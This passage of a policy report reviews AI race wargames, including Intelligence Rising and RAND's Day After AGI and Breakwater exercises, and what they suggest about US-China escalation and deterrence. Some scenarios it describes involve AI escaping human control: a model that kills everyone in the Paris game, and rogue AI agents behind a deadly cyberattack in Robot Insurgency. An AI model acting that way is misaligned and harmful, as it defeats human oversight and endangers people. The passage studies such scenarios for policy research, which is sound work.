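| The Chinese government and Chinese companies act as one | The players did this themselves, without instructions, and often sat at the same table |

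The attacks near the end of the simulated races resemble a result in the RAND race models, where cooperation breaks down once both sides know which round is the last. Unlike a player, a real government would have to live with the consequences of its attack for decades. But a government that believed it was about to lose its independence to a rival's AI might also think of the race as having a last round, so the pattern could occur in real races too.

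A game in Paris shows how much a facilitator can decide. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers playing Intelligence Rising. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The facilitator, Gruetzemacher, told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are, though nobody on the Chinese team had chosen to invade. Because Gruetzemacher ran the game, it is not independent evidence for the 2024 findings.

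His ruling had some basis in earlier games. In about a third of the most recent games in the 2024 study, computing power was the main reason for China's moves against Taiwan, and Chinese forces seized the chip factories. The seizures slowed the Western companies but did not stop them. In reality, Beijing has so far answered American chip controls with export controls of its own. But Washington has never blocked all chip sales, so there is no real example of what a complete block would do.

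The Paris game ended in a simulated 2027, when one team deployed a model without being sure it was safe. The model escaped human control and killed everyone. TIME points out that the game's rules assume that very powerful AI is coming soon and is likely to be dangerous. Gruetzemacher said he hoped the players would leave with a stronger sense of how fast things can go wrong. That is a reasonable aim for a teaching game, but it also gives the facilitator a reason to prefer alarming endings.

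### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND has since run a series of shorter exercises called Day After AGI. Ten to 16 people spend two hours playing the members of the US National Security Council who advise the president, with no preparation. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and the crisis develops over two turns. Nobody plays China, so the exercises show how Americans reason about a rival but not how the rival would respond.

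*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within twelve months. In the second turn, an American company says it has reached AGI and asks the government for help.

Players often recommended investing more in American AI, relaxing energy rules and giving laboratories access to sensitive or classified data. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about losing control of AI were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. All the players had read the same scenario and followed the same rules, so neither can explain the difference.

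In the second published scenario, Robot Insurgency, players try to identify an attacker. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran it four times, beginning in spring 2025 (*Infinite Potential*, 2025). As the game opens, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

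In the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to act before China could move in places such as the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks.

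The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. Some players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible for the attack, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached.

A simple example shows why uncertainty favours self-protection and further investigation. Suppose a government knows that either China or a rogue AI was responsible for an incident, but not which. Confronting China is worth 10 if China did it and −40 if it did not. Asking China for help is worth 20 if a rogue AI did it and −20 if China did. Doing neither, while protecting itself and continuing to investigate, is worth 0. Confronting China is then better than doing neither only if the chance that China did it is above 80 percent, and asking for help only if that chance is below 50 percent.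 Between those figures, the government does best to protect itself and keep investigating.

In other cyber exercises, described in a report carried by The Republic of Agora (2025), players also responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure that a government was behind an attack. In a game about Russia, one security company blamed the Russian government with high confidence and another blamed activist hackers. Some players were still willing to accuse Russia publicly and begin retaliating before they were certain, because the attack was so severe.

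Doubt about who had attacked slowed the RAND players down, but uncertainty about whether more attacks would follow pushed them to act faster and take more aggressive and preventive measures. A government facing a suspected act of AI sabotage would probably feel both pressures at once.

The series had grown considerably by April 2026. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants on a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. Girven, a researcher on the project, describes the series as a growing body of evidence on how people reason about AGI policy. The series is much weaker evidence of what governments would do, because the players only give advice and never see a rival respond to it.

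### Why threats are rare in the games

Players in these exercises raced when they thought a lead would last and time was short. They struck, or prepared to, when a rival seemed close to finishing or when they were confident it had attacked them. There is much less evidence of deterrence, and none of the twelve recurring patterns in the 2024 study is of a threat making a rival stop.

The rules of Intelligence Rising may be part of the reason. A threat works only if the rival has time to hear it, decide and be seen to comply. But all the teams commit to their moves at once, and each turn represents two years, so a team that issues a warning and waits a turn may find that its rival has already finished. The gradual escalation that MAIM's supporters recommend would also be hard to fit into a handful of turns. Players in the Day After exercises have nobody to threaten, since they all advise the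 same president. The facilitators may also remember few of the threats that worked, just as successful deterrence is hard to find in the historical record.

The players' backgrounds probably explain some findings better than others. Five of the 43 Intelligence Rising games took place at conferences of the Effective Altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk, and at least 39 games included people who worked in AI or were training to. Yet the players raced and skipped safety work. Familiarity with the dangers is unlikely to have made them race, though the game's victory conditions may have.

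The Robot Insurgency runs allow a rough comparison between officials and analysts. All eleven players in the fourth run were current or former officials, while eleven of the twelve in the third were analysts, most of them junior. Players in every run, officials and analysts alike, treated identifying the attacker as critical. But the scenario deliberately left the attacker's identity open, so any group would probably have spent much of its time on the question.

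RAND's Breakwater, from April 2026, is a two-player game about preventive attack in the rivalry between the United States and China. It is easier to repeat than a game that needs a dozen officials, so its designers could change one of the players' beliefs, such as when AGI will arrive, and see whether they attack sooner. The sabotage example earlier in this report implies that they will if waiting would make an attack much less likely to succeed. A careful player would also need to believe that the rival's project was dangerous before attacking, and an early date for AGI does not establish that.

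The people best placed to play these games have done so in secret. In 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, began a planning exercise on AGI in the White House Situation Room with officials from several departments. He told TIME that they simulated moves by the United States and China to see how the race might develop, but he would not say how the exercises ended.
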